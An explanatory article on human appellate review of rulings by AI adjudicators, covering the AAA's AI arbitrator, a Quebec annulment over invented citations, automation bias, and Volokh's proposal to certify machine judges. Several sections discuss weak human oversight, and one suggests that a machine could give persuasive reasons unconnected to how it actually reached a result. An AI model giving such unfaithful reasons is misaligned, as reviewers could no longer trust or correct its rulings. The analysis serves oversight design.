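# Human appellate review of precedent set by AI adjudicators

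## What it means for humans to review precedent made by machines

Human appellate review of machine-made precedent is an arrangement in which AI systems settle disputes, their rulings guide later rulings, and a court or council of people can examine and change those rulings. No known institution has all of these parts, but several have some of them. Courts in a number of countries use AI to draft judgments, the American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator whose rulings a human signs, and researchers have drawn up designs for settling disputes between software agents. The worry is that a machine that settles a great many disputes, each in line with the last, ends up making law that no person wrote or voted for. People could in principle supervise it as higher courts supervise lower ones, but it is much less clear whether they could do so in practice once there are more rulings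 than anyone can read and the reasoning in them exceeds the reviewer's own abilities.

### The vocabulary of appeal

An adjudicator is a person or system that decides disputes, such as a judge or an arbitrator. An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides them, whether or not a person signs the decision afterwards. A precedent is a past ruling used in deciding later cases. Later decision-makers must follow binding precedents, while they give weight to persuasive precedents but may depart from them.

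Someone who thinks a ruling is wrong can appeal to a higher body, which can affirm the ruling, reverse it, or remand the case (send it back to the first court). According to Doc McKee's *The Appellate Role*, part of an open textbook, a trial court's decision affects only the parties before it, while an appeal court's written opinion guides lower courts in later cases. In such a system, senior judges have usually examined a rule before it applies to people outside the original case.

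The standard of review sets how much weight an appeal court gives to the first decision, from none to near-total deference. In American practice, according to the reference article *Appellate court*, the standard depends on the kind of question. On a question of fact, such as whether a light was red, the appeal court ordinarily defers to the trial judge or jury, who saw the witnesses, and looks only for clear error. On a question of law, such as what a statute requires, it decides anew, with no deference. This arrangement works well when senior judges know the law at least as well as junior ones. It works less well when a very capable machine makes the first decision, because the human reviewer must then work unaided on the legal questions where the machine's reasoning may be hardest to follow.

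Appeals serve a private purpose, correcting wrong decisions in particular cases, and a public one, which includes developing the law and establishing precedents. The English judge Lord Woolf drew this distinction in his report on access to justice, as summarised in a conference paper from Courts of New Zealand (2010). Oldfather (2010), in *Error Correction*, observed that scholars had written a vast amount about judicial law-making but rather little about error correction, apparently because they thought it straightforward, and he disagreed with them. He noted that the American court system reflects a belief that legal questions have correct answers which judges simply find. Where a question has no single correct answer, it is hard to say what error the reviewer is looking for.

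A bad precedent does more harm than a bad result because it wrongs the loser in every later case it governs. Much of its effect occurs outside adjudication, because people who know the rule stop doing what it forbids or stop objecting to what it allows. A bad precedent is also harder to spot, since a reviewer who checks only whether the arbiter followed the law will approve later rulings that apply it faithfully. But one reversal corrects the rule for all future cases, so an hour spent reviewing a rule should do more good than an hour spent reviewing a result, provided that the reviewer can find the rule.

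### A dispute over low airspace

Suppose each person (the "principal") has a capable AI agent that buys, books, negotiates and delivers on their behalf. The principals' interests conflict too often and too fast for human courts to handle, so machine arbiters decide the disputes. Their rulings become, in practice, the limits on what every agent may do.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes how AI agents could take on legal roles. They become subjects of law in practice because their acts either comply with it or break it, consumers of law when they sign contracts or go to court, and producers and enforcers of law when they write, interpret and administer it. Kolt doesn't predict when superintelligent agents will take on these roles, but points out that AI agents can already produce legislation and opinions that resemble a judge's.

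In a hypothetical case, A and B live on the same street, and each has a delivery agent that flies small drones. Both agents want the same strip of low airspace at the same hour. They take the dispute to an arbiter, which rules that the agent that files its route first keeps the strip and the other may fly beneath it. A is content, and B mostly is too. But nobody consulted C, who lives under the strip, and the ruling has brought a second stream of drones down to the height of C's bedroom window.

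C is a non-principal, a person whom the ruling affects but whom nobody represented in the dispute. C may well have an agent too, but that agent was not a party. If the ruling applied only to this dispute, C would have a grievance against two neighbours. If later arbiters follow it, everyone who lives under a useful strip of air has the same grievance, and the rule responsible comes from a case in which both sides had reason to like that rule.

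### Three ways a ruling becomes precedent

A ruling can become precedent in the familiar way, through citation. The arbiter publishes its ruling, and later arbiters look it up and follow it. Some evidence suggests that machines would follow precedent unusually closely. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction. On average, the judges discounted the precedent and leaned towards the sympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy.

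*Silicon Formalism* (2026), by the same two authors, tested the newer GPT-5 on a routine question about which of two states' laws should govern a claim for damages after a car accident. The model reached the legally correct outcome every time. The 61 federal judges who had been given the same materials did so 52 per cent of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing between two answers.

The result suggests that machines would apply rules more reliably than human judges, but a machine that follows every precedent also follows the bad ones. A human judge who quietly declines to apply a rule is in error by the experiment's definition, but may also be limiting the harm done by a rule that works badly. Posner and Saran raise the possibility that such departures help the law to develop and keep it acceptable to the public, in which case a strictly rule-following machine would endanger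 the rule of law. It is also uncertain how far the finding generalises. The same article cites work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that older models often gave inconsistent answers to the same legal question, some of them on up to half of the queries.

Rulings can also spread when developers train later models on records of past decisions, because the models absorb the patterns in those decisions without citing any case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this to judging, because both judges and models use the structure of past decisions to analyse a new situation, and that structure constrains what they can produce. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that errors and biases could compound with each generation of models, since the outputs of widely used models enter the public data that developers use to build the next ones.

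Removing machine-written text from the training data would only partly help. Models already influence what people do before anyone records it as human behaviour, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that a clean archive cannot make that behaviour independent of the models again. Once drone operators everywhere plan around the fly-beneath rule, records of low-airspace use will show it as normal practice, even if every copy of the ruling has been deleted.

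Finally, a single model may decide similar cases the same way, even if it neither cites earlier rulings nor was trained on them. If one model hears all disputes about low airspace, it will tend to reach the fly-beneath solution whenever the facts are similar. This uniformity has the advantage of treating like cases alike, which the judges in the car-accident experiment did not do. But it also removes the disagreement between courts that might show a rule to be doubtful. Kolt expects that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take a larger part in making it.

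Training or the use of a single model can produce uniform outcomes even when no rule makes past rulings binding. These outcomes are de facto precedent, but they leave no document to appeal against. If arbiters cite past rulings, C can point to a text, and a council that overrules it can tell every later arbiter to stop using it. A rule that arises through training exists only as a tendency in a model's numerical weights, mixed up with everything else the model learned, and deleting the original ruling changes nothing in models that developers have already trained.

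A single model produces a document for each dispute, but none of these documents is the source of the rule. C could win an appeal about C's own street, and the model would still decide the next street's case as before. C needs to challenge the model itself or its operator's instructions. A council could order the operator to change either one, but that would be closer to regulating than to hearing an appeal.

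### Who decides in court today

Courts have not gone nearly this far. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares Brazil, China and the United States. Formally, the three are broadly similar in that AI assists and a human judge is responsible for the judgment, with some exceptions in China. Actual practice varies much more.

Brazil had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, and its judges each close more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. Its courts have built their own generative AI systems to help with drafts. A March 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice forbids judges to ask generative AI what they should decide and requires the final reasoning and judgment to remain human in substance as well as in form. Ferrari, a federal judge, sat on the group that drafted the resolution. But 8.6 rulings in an eight-hour day leave a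 judge less than an hour for each, even before any other work, which is a strong reason to accept a good draft.

In China, the Same Type Case Reference system, introduced in 2015, finds comparable past cases, and accountability rules require judges to decide consistently with them. According to Ferrari and colleagues, a judge who departs from the recommendation of FaXin, a newer national model, triggers an alert that calls in a supervisor, and the record counts in the judge's performance review. This reverses the usual direction of appeal, because the judge's departure from the machine triggers the review. Litigants see the judgment but not the data or algorithms behind it, and AI-influenced decisions become training data for later ones. In Hangzhou, a "Robojudge" can itself decide some e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes. Ferrari and colleagues rely on public documents and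 secondary literature for China, and they say it is unclear how many decisions there involve AI.

American courts are more cautious and more scattered. More than 50 are testing AI tools for research, document review and case management, while state bodies insist in their guidance that only judges can decide cases. The tools courts have used longest are risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Man and Machine* and found that judges often override the scores, which have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges seem to remain in control of those decisions, but most of these tools are old-fashioned statistical formulas, and a number is probably easier to ignore than a well-argued draft judgment.

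In November 2026 a public dispute arose over whether humans or AI should hold final authority. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, while leaders at Meta and OpenAI defended human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI should stay subject to democratic processes and that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

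### Four questions about any system of review

"Human control" can mean very different things, and four questions help to distinguish them. The first is who initiates the review. In an ordinary appeal the losing party does, and *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives an economic reason for this. Litigants have information about whether a decision was mistaken, so letting the disappointed ones appeal reveals errors at low cost, since the higher tribunal sits in only some of the cases. That works for A and B but not for C, who has the information but no standing to appeal. When both parties accept a ruling, the absence of an appeal is poor evidence that the rule is sound.

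Review also depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer might get the ruling alone, the ruling with the evidence and the arbiter's stated reasons, or a set of similar rulings side by side. Only a reviewer who compares similar rulings can see de facto precedent, because each ruling on its own may look like a sensible answer to a local dispute. Stated reasons help only if they match what produced the decision.

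Reviewers also differ in whether they can change the result for the parties, the rule for everyone, or the model that will decide the next case. A body that can only annul individual rulings cannot change a rule that is encoded in the model.

Human reviewers can miss many errors even in routine work. Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on a tool that checks default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant fails to respond, and Ferrari and colleagues report early results in which AI may detect errors in up to 10 per cent of cases, against 1 per cent for human review. Reading every ruling also takes staff in proportion to the number of rulings. If an arbiter issues 10,000 rulings a day and a careful review takes one hour, reading them all would take about 2,300 full-time reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year. A council of a dozen would have to leave nearly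 all the rulings unread, or else review something that grows more slowly in number, such as the rules or the models.

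## Arbitration: a human signs each ruling and a court may annul it

Arbitration is a private way of settling disputes in which the parties agree, usually in a contract, to let a neutral person decide. Courts enforce the ruling, called an award, much as they enforce a judgment. Because the procedure comes from the parties' agreement, they can bring in a machine without waiting for a legislature. The machine drafts the award, an arbitrator reviews and signs it, and a judge can annul it if the losing party asks. Both checks are weaker than an ordinary appeal, because it is hard for an arbitrator to doubt a finished draft and the law mostly keeps judges from asking whether an award is right.

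### From filing to signature

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a not-for-profit body that has administered more than eight million cases since 1926. On 3 November 2025, it announced that its AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, without live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

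The procedure follows the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 18 February 2026. A claimant files online and pays $2,500, and the respondent has 10 business days to accept the AI process. If the respondent declines, the AAA refunds the fee, and a case that already falls under an AAA arbitration clause goes to ordinary arbitration. By accepting, both sides consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues. The association's public description, *AI Arbitrator*, gives the software a smaller role, stating that it does not decide cases on its own and that a human always decides the outcome.

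Each side then submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, in rounds of 10 business days. The AI summarises these submissions, and the parties can correct the summaries before the next step. The AI also writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, and the parties can comment on this account.

From here on, the parties see nothing until the end. The AI summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit the summary. It then analyses each issue, and drafts an award with brief reasons only after the arbitrator has given feedback on the analysis. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. This is better than giving the arbitrator a finished award to sign, because an arbitrator who spots a misunderstood issue early can stop the mistake from spreading through the draft.

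The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's national roster, and the rules give no criteria for the choice. A party can object on grounds such as bias, in which case the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints another. Nothing suggests that the software is more likely to pick people who approve its drafts, but a random draw would rule that out at no cost.

The award is due five business days after the feedback stage closes. The $2,500 has to cover both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. Even if all of it went to an arbitrator charging $400 an hour, it would buy just over six hours of work, so the price is workable only if the human doesn't redo the case from the beginning.

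After the arbitrator signs, the parties have 10 business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision itself. The parties also agree never to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify about the case, even if someone later suspects that the arbitrator signed the ruling without reading it.

### Few cases and early figures

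The association advertises resolution 20–25 per cent faster than its traditional process and costs 35–45 per cent lower. Three weeks before the launch, it had published nearly the same figures in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* as results of "early testing", so they cannot have come from completed public cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a different AAA estimate, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, or 40 to 50 per cent. Parties who use all the time the rules allow will not finish that quickly, because the response period and three rounds of submissions alone take 40 business days, or eight weeks.

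Hardly anyone used the system in its first months. *The surprising case for AI judges*, The Verge's February 2026 interview with Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, reported that it had one case. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reported that the system had not issued its first award as of March, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The AAA has since opened it to commercial disputes, which must also involve only two parties and be decided on documents alone.

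The AAA also has not published how often arbitrators change the drafts or by how much, which would reveal the most about the human's role. Diana Didia, its chief technology officer, presented the system to the UN's trade law commission in February 2026. According to her slides, *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026), the AAA tested the system against completed cases before launch and continues to check its accuracy through the edits that humans make, but the slides do not include an edit rate.

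### How past awards shape later ones

An arbitrator's award does not bind later arbitrators, so it formally sets no precedent. Most later arbitrators never see it, because arbitration is usually confidential, and the AAA's rules keep AI-led cases confidential too.

But the association trained its system on past awards. *International Arbitration*, the law firm Akin Gump's account of the launch, reports that the developers used more than 1,500 construction awards and added expert-labelled examples. The AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey helped to build the system. According to the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the models work from defined collections of text, and the system looks up relevant passages before it reasons, partly for consistency.

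Suppose a builder does extra work at the owner's spoken request, although the contract requires a written order for any change, and that the arbitrator denied payment for such work in most of the 1,500 awards. The model will then tend to draft a refusal, even though no one adopted this as a rule, and the draft need not mention any past award. In court, the builder's lawyer could read the earlier cases and argue that they were different or wrong, but in arbitration the lawyer cannot read the past awards and may not suspect that they matter.

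In *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, the law firm Hahn Loeser asks which cases were used to train the AI arbitrator and who won them. Even a fair sample of awards would be an unrepresentative sample of disputes, because parties settle many cases before an arbitrator rules. If owners tend to settle when the builder has a strong claim, the remaining awards will make builders' claims look weaker than they are.

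The AAA's testing of the system could reinforce the pattern. Didia gives "human parity" as the benchmark, rather than theoretical perfection. That is a sensible target for a new tool, and perhaps the only practical one, since nobody has a list of correct answers for construction disputes. But if testers measure parity by agreement with completed cases, they will score a draft as correct when it repeats an old mistake and as wrong when it avoids one.

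Quinn Emanuel notes that reasoning derived from past outcomes has the benefit of making results more predictable. But the reviewing arbitrator sees one builder at a time, and the unwritten rule would be visible only to someone who compared many drafts. The association's AI Governance Committee, which oversees the model's outputs, could make that comparison, though it is a private body that answers to no court.

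The AI can also influence disputes that never reach a human arbitrator. The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of analysis to predict an outcome from one party's submission. A builder who gets a discouraging prediction may drop the claim. The dispute then ends because of the model's tendency, with no award for anyone to review.

### An arbitrator without a human

Arbitrus, another American product, is sold as an arbitrator that needs no human beside it. Its makers tested it on 100 disputes they had invented. Invented disputes let a tester change one fact and see whether the result changes as it should. But the people who wrote the problems also had to decide what counted as a good answer, and real files tend to be messier, with missing invoices and emails that contradict each other. The sample is also small. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, even a system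 that made no mistakes in 100 cases could have a true error rate of about 3 per cent, which at 10,000 rulings a day would mean 300 wrong ones.

It is also unclear whether American courts would enforce such an award. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforceability is questionable where no human signs off. She also pointed to an argument for enforcement. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and two companies might agree to let a machine decide. If courts accept that argument, parties could choose whether to pay for a human to sign the award.

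### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

On 22 April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the case, *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award written by AI before. The parties had engaged a human arbitrator in the usual way, and nobody had agreed to an AI process.

The dispute was about money for care homes. ARIHQ, an association representing accommodation providers, had signed a national agreement in 2018 on behalf of one of them, Centre de Santé Osman. Under the agreement, a provider with a complaint had to send written notice within 90 days. In 2021 Osman asked the public health authority for retroactive payments, and the authority refused. ARIHQ sent its notice nearly three years later, claiming about 1.2 million Canadian dollars. The arbitrator held that the 90-day limit was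 valid and dismissed the claim as too late.

ARIHQ and Osman asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. They argued that the arbitrator was wrong about the law, because the statutory time limit is three years and a contract cannot shorten it. They also argued that he had not followed the proper procedure, because there was strong evidence that AI had drafted the award.

The argument about the time limit failed. A Quebec court hearing an application to annul an award may not re-examine the merits of the dispute. It can annul an award that is contrary to public order, but this exception is narrow. In *Desputeaux v. Éditions Chouette* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada held that an arbitrator's misreading of a mandatory rule justifies annulment only if the outcome itself conflicts with fundamental principles of public order. An award will therefore normally stand even if the arbitrator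 was wrong about a deadline on which the whole claim depends.

The argument about procedure succeeded. Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure, and the judge read this to require a significant violation that undermines the integrity of the process. The court reasoned that parties choose arbitration largely to choose who decides, and that they may expect that person to decide and give reasons personally. An arbitrator therefore cannot delegate the core of the decision to anyone else, including a machine.

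The court then considered the arbitrator's citations to court decisions and scholarly writings that did not exist. They were central to his reasoning, and he had not checked them. The court therefore concluded that he had in effect delegated his authority. It added that a decision-maker who uses AI has stricter duties than a lawyer who does so, because a decision's legitimacy comes from the reasons the decision-maker gives.

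Invented citations do not necessarily show that an arbitrator delegated the decision. He might decide himself that the claim was late, then ask a chatbot for authorities to support that conclusion. That would be careless, but he would still have made the decision. The court would presumably answer that giving reasons is part of deciding, so an arbitrator who lets a machine supply the central reasons has delegated part of the job, whatever he privately thought. European data protection law applies a similar idea to decisions that rely heavily on a machine's score.

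The judgment doesn't ban AI from arbitration. Wolters Kluwer stresses that the court would not annul every award with a wrong citation or some AI assistance, and that it might have upheld this one if the arbitrator had checked his sources or if the false sources had been marginal. Courts elsewhere may follow the reasoning, because the Quebec provision closely mirrors one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards.

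The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. It did not decide whether a contract may impose a 90-day limit, although the agreement was national and other providers presumably face the same clause. The new arbitrator may well uphold the limit again, citing genuine authorities, and a court would then have no obvious reason to intervene. In that case, ARIHQ would lose its 1.2 million dollars despite winning its case about AI, and no judge would have examined the limit.

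### Narrower grounds in the United States

An American court would have been less likely to annul the award. The Federal Arbitration Act lets judges vacate awards on a few grounds, chiefly that the arbitrators exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or showed bias. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. He doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to vacate an award.

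*LaPaglia v. Valve* might have tested this. A claimant against the video game company Valve alleged that an AAA arbitrator had outsourced his role by using ChatGPT to decide the dispute in 2024, before the association had its own AI system, and had combined claims without consent. In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the petition without deciding the outsourcing question. The Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over such petitions, and the claimant had neither an issue of federal law nor the $75,000 in dispute that a case between citizens of different states requires. The small claims that providers are most likely to give to an AI are also most likely to fall below that threshold, which leaves them to the state courts.

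Parties cannot get a broader appeal to the courts by writing one into their contract, because the US Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the Act's grounds are exclusive. But they can agree to a private appeal. Since 2013 the AAA has had optional rules that let a second panel of arbitrators correct serious errors of law and clearly wrong findings of fact. The rules for AI-led cases do not mention this option. Adding it would be the simplest way to give machine-drafted awards something like appellate review, although the second panel would cost far more than the $2,500 first decision.

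In January 2026 the California senate passed SB 574, a bill that would forbid arbitrators to delegate decisions to generative AI. The law firm Reed Smith concluded in *California Senate Bill 574 Proposes AI Regulations for Attorneys, Arbitrators* (2026) that the bill as then drafted would keep the AAA's system out of California-based arbitrations. The AAA, however, firmly maintains that its human arbitrators make the decisions. A later version of the bill, described in Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), kept the ban on delegation. Horton warned that a categorical ban on AI could conflict with the federal Act, which overrides state policies that interfere with the basic features of arbitration.

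### A bad award with real citations

After the Quebec judgment, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as an invented case. Probably nobody could detect it with the powers courts have now.

Suppose the AI drafts a ruling against the builder and supports it with real decisions in which builders lost because they had no written order. It misses another line of decisions, in which an owner who knowingly accepted the extra work had to pay for it. The arbitrator looks up the cited decisions, finds that they are real and accurately quoted, and signs the ruling.

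The Quebec court would have had little basis for annulling this award. The builder could argue that the award misstates the law, but the court may not correct errors on the merits. The builder could also argue that the arbitrator delegated the decision, but would need evidence, and the award would look like the work of a careful arbitrator. An American court would not even read the reasons.

An invented citation is unusually easy for a reviewer to catch, because anyone with a legal database can find it in minutes without following the argument. The Quebec court could use it as proof that the arbitrator had not done his job, and so act on a badly reasoned award without ruling on the reasoning. This works only as long as AI systems invent citations. The AAA designed its system to look up real sources, which should make invented ones rare. That is better for the parties, but it also removes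 the one sign by which a court has so far recognised an arbitrator who did not check.

The AAA's users would face a further difficulty because they agreed to an AI-led procedure, whereas in Quebec the AI was a departure from the procedure the parties expected. A losing party would have to show that the human skipped the review that the rules promise. The obvious evidence would be a comparison between the draft and the signed award, but the parties never see the draft. They may request copies of stored case documents, but the association decides which are confidential or privileged. They have also given up the right to question the arbitrator.

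The association could fix much of this by keeping the draft, the edits and the arbitrator's notes, and releasing them to a court on request. A judge could then see whether the arbitrator had engaged with the issues before signing, though an unchanged draft would not prove neglect, since the draft may have been good. But these records would give the losing party in every case a new reason to litigate, and parties choose arbitration partly to avoid litigation.

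### How well people check a machine's draft

If courts can rarely catch a bad award, preventing one depends almost entirely on the arbitrator. But people who review a machine's output tend to accept it without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that requiring oversight can make matters worse because it creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty tools.

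Green wrote before chatbots were widely used, and most of the tools he considered produced scores or recommendations. Newer work suggests that fluent text has a similar effect. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The doctors with the faulty advice scored about 73 per cent on average and the others about 85 per cent, although all of them had taken a course on using AI.

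Some of that gap may come from good advice helping, since no group worked without AI. Arbitrators also differ from doctors, because they have days to think and a professional habit of distrusting what people tell them. But the Quebec arbitrator had both advantages and still signed a ruling that cited authorities that did not exist. Early results on default judgments in Los Angeles also suggest that legal professionals miss a good deal in routine files.

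American judges often override risk scores, but a draft award is harder to reject than a score. It comes with a chronology, an analysis of each issue and a conclusion that follows from them. To disagree, the arbitrator has to find the weak step in the reasoning and write something better within five business days.

Defenders of the AAA's design can reasonably reply that it doesn't rely on the arbitrator alone. The parties check the summaries first, and they are well placed to do so because they know the facts and could lose money if the AI has misread an invoice. Arbitrators are trained to review AI analyses, and they comment on the issues before a draft exists. They also have so few cases that they don't face the time pressure that Brazilian judges do.

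The parties' checks probably catch many factual errors. But the parties never see the legal analysis or the draft, so these checks would not have helped the builder whose AI arbitrator overlooked half the case law. Letting both sides comment on the draft, as some courts already do by issuing tentative rulings, would fix much of this problem and add another week or two. The short docket is reassuring only for now, since the AAA expects the system to bring more cases, and arbitrators who have seen 50 good drafts will presumably read the next one less carefully than the first.

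Even if the association publishes its rate of edits, a low rate could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them closely. A better test, which would be easy to run, would be to plant known errors in practice drafts, including legal errors with genuine citations, and count how many the arbitrators find. Green recommends something similar for governments, which he thinks should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

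### The case for a fresh look

*Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, by the Louisiana appeal judge Scott Schlegel, argues that appeal judges in the ordinary courts should stop giving their usual deference on the facts wherever AI has helped with the decision. They would instead review findings of fact, rulings on evidence and awards of damages afresh.

He asks, "Why would we ever give deference to a bot?" He argues that appeal courts can defer to a trial judge because the judge can explain how the evidence led to the result, whereas no one can look inside an AI system to see why it weighed the evidence as it did. Its training data may contain biases that an appeal court cannot examine. And the usual reasons for deference, such as the trial judge's chance to watch the witnesses, may not hold when a machine assessed the evidence.

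The point about witnesses is the most persuasive, and it applies fully to cases like the AAA's, where a machine decides from documents alone. A human reviewer with the same documents is in just as good a position to judge the facts. The point about explanation is weaker, because human judges cannot fully account for their own hunches, and an AI system will produce as many reasons as anyone asks for. The stated reasons need to be the real ones, and that is uncertain for both, though appeal courts have centuries of experience with human judges' reasons.

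Schlegel concedes that fresh review would add to appeal courts' workload and could slow them down. Another problem is that the same rule would cover a judge who uses AI to sort exhibits and one who signs a machine's findings unread, though only the second has given up nearly all of the decision. An appeal court would need to know how the trial judge had used the tool, but judges who expected to lose deference by disclosing their use of AI would have a reason to conceal it.

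Appeal judges who start from the machine's draft may be swayed by it in the same way as the person who signed it. A fresh review would be worth more if the judges read the evidence and reached a provisional view before seeing the draft, perhaps using their own AI tools to search the record. That would make review even more expensive, so a court could afford it only in a small share of cases.

Adopting the proposal in arbitration would require new legislation, because courts do not review arbitral findings of fact under any standard. Even then, the proposal would help only the builders who appealed, because the model would keep drafting refusals for the rest.

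## Volokh's proposal: test the machine judge once instead of reviewing its rulings

A reviewer who examined the model rather than its awards could help all of the builders at once. Under certification, an authority tests and approves an adjudicator, then does not review its individual rulings. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, made a detailed case for certifying machine judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He wrote the article as a thought experiment and admitted that programs might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity. Programs now write such arguments, so courts and arbitration bodies could try his proposal.

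### The blind test

Volokh calls his procedure the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. To test a program that writes legal arguments, for example, the organisers would hire ten lawyers to write ten briefs each and have the program write on the same issues. Ten retired judges would then read the briefs without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to be perfect, because the people it would replace aren't. The standard rises with the job, so a program meant for a supreme court would have to match experienced appeal judges.

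On questions of law, the evaluators decide whether an opinion persuades them that its result is right. Volokh prefers this to a direct test of correctness because lawyers disagree about what makes a ruling correct, and a single lawyer may find several answers defensible. He argues that evaluators who are persuaded by an opinion have already judged its result correct, by whatever theory of correctness they hold. On questions of fact, the organisers instead pick cases in which they know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later, and count how often each contestant gets the facts right.

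A machine could pass the test by drafting the best opinion for every possible outcome and then choosing the most persuasive one. Its stated reasons would support the result without describing how the machine reached it. Volokh accepts this because human judges can't fully explain their decisions either. That reply is fair as far as the parties are concerned, but less satisfactory for precedent, because later arbiters and the public plan around the reasons. If the reasons had little to do with the result, they are a poor guide to how the machine will rule next, and a council that corrected them might not change its later rulings at all.

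### From associate to partner

Volokh compares approving an AI judge to promoting an associate at a law firm. The partners check each of the associate's drafts until they judge the associate's work as a whole good enough to stop checking. He calls this a switch from retail to wholesale evaluation. A court would first use the program to draft opinions for human judges, much as the AAA's arbitrators use theirs. If the judges almost never had to revise the drafts, and the program also passed the blind test, the court would let it decide cases by itself. In the United States this would require constitutional amendments, so Volokh expects it to happen first in private arbitration. For example, a consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and the range of acceptable results.

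He also suggests a way to find out whether human editing is worth paying for. A blind panel would compare the program's unedited briefs with human-edited ones, and if it found no measurable difference, the client could drop the editor. The AAA could run the same test on its awards. The test would be more informative than the rate of edits, since an arbitrator can change many words without improving anything. But a panel that overlooks the same legal errors as the arbitrator would also find no difference, so this test would need planted errors too.

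The promotion analogy is weaker for what happens after the promotion. A new partner handles only a small part of the firm's work and still has colleagues who notice odd advice. A firm also has much more experience with the mistakes people make than with those of a new kind of program.

Volokh would keep human review where the tests reveal a weakness. For example, if evaluators found that a program's new rules fitted badly with existing ones, he would have people review the opinions that proposed such rules, or perhaps all of its opinions. This is sensible, but it depends on the evaluators knowing which existing rules to compare. In the drone dispute, a rule that the first to file keeps the airspace fits well with how many registries work. Evaluators might not think to compare it with the law on noise, because neither A nor B had any reason to mention noise.

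### Letting the machine make law

Volokh extends the argument to appeal judges, whose job includes developing the law. Most of their cases are technical. In the years he looked at, about half of the US Supreme Court's decisions were unanimous, and more than two-thirds had at most two dissents. People already choose senior judges partly by whether their past opinions are persuasive, and Volokh sees no reason to treat a program differently. Since people disagree about how judges should interpret the law, elected politicians could be the evaluators and put controversial cases in the test.

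If machines both apply and develop the law, appeals may have little point. In a footnote, Volokh asks why anyone would have a program's decision reviewed by much the same program. He allows that one design may be better at applying the law and another at developing it, in which case an appeal from the first to the second could still be useful.

For questions that depend on a society's deepest values, he suggests an all-human "Highest Constitutional Council", whose members might be chosen for wisdom or moral character rather than legal skill. Either the council or Congress would select the cases, and the machine would keep about 90 per cent of the chief justice's job. This is close to human appellate review of machine-made precedent, but it covers only disputes that someone has recognised as important. Cases on abortion and gun rights would easily reach the council, but a rule about how high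 delivery drones may fly would look technical and would probably stay with the machine until many people complained.

A judge who adopts a new rule also has to predict how people will respond to it and whether it will be hard to apply in later cases. Volokh admits that evaluators aren't good at predicting these things, so a program might pass because they find its wrong predictions plausible. He still thinks their verdict is the best measure available, since the people who choose human judges have the same limitation.

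An authority could also record what the program predicted when it adopted the fly-beneath rule, then check a year later whether disputes had fallen and how low the drones were flying. This would mean returning to the rulings after approval, which certification was supposed to make unnecessary. Random audits, in which people review a sample of rulings, would supplement the original test with little extra work.

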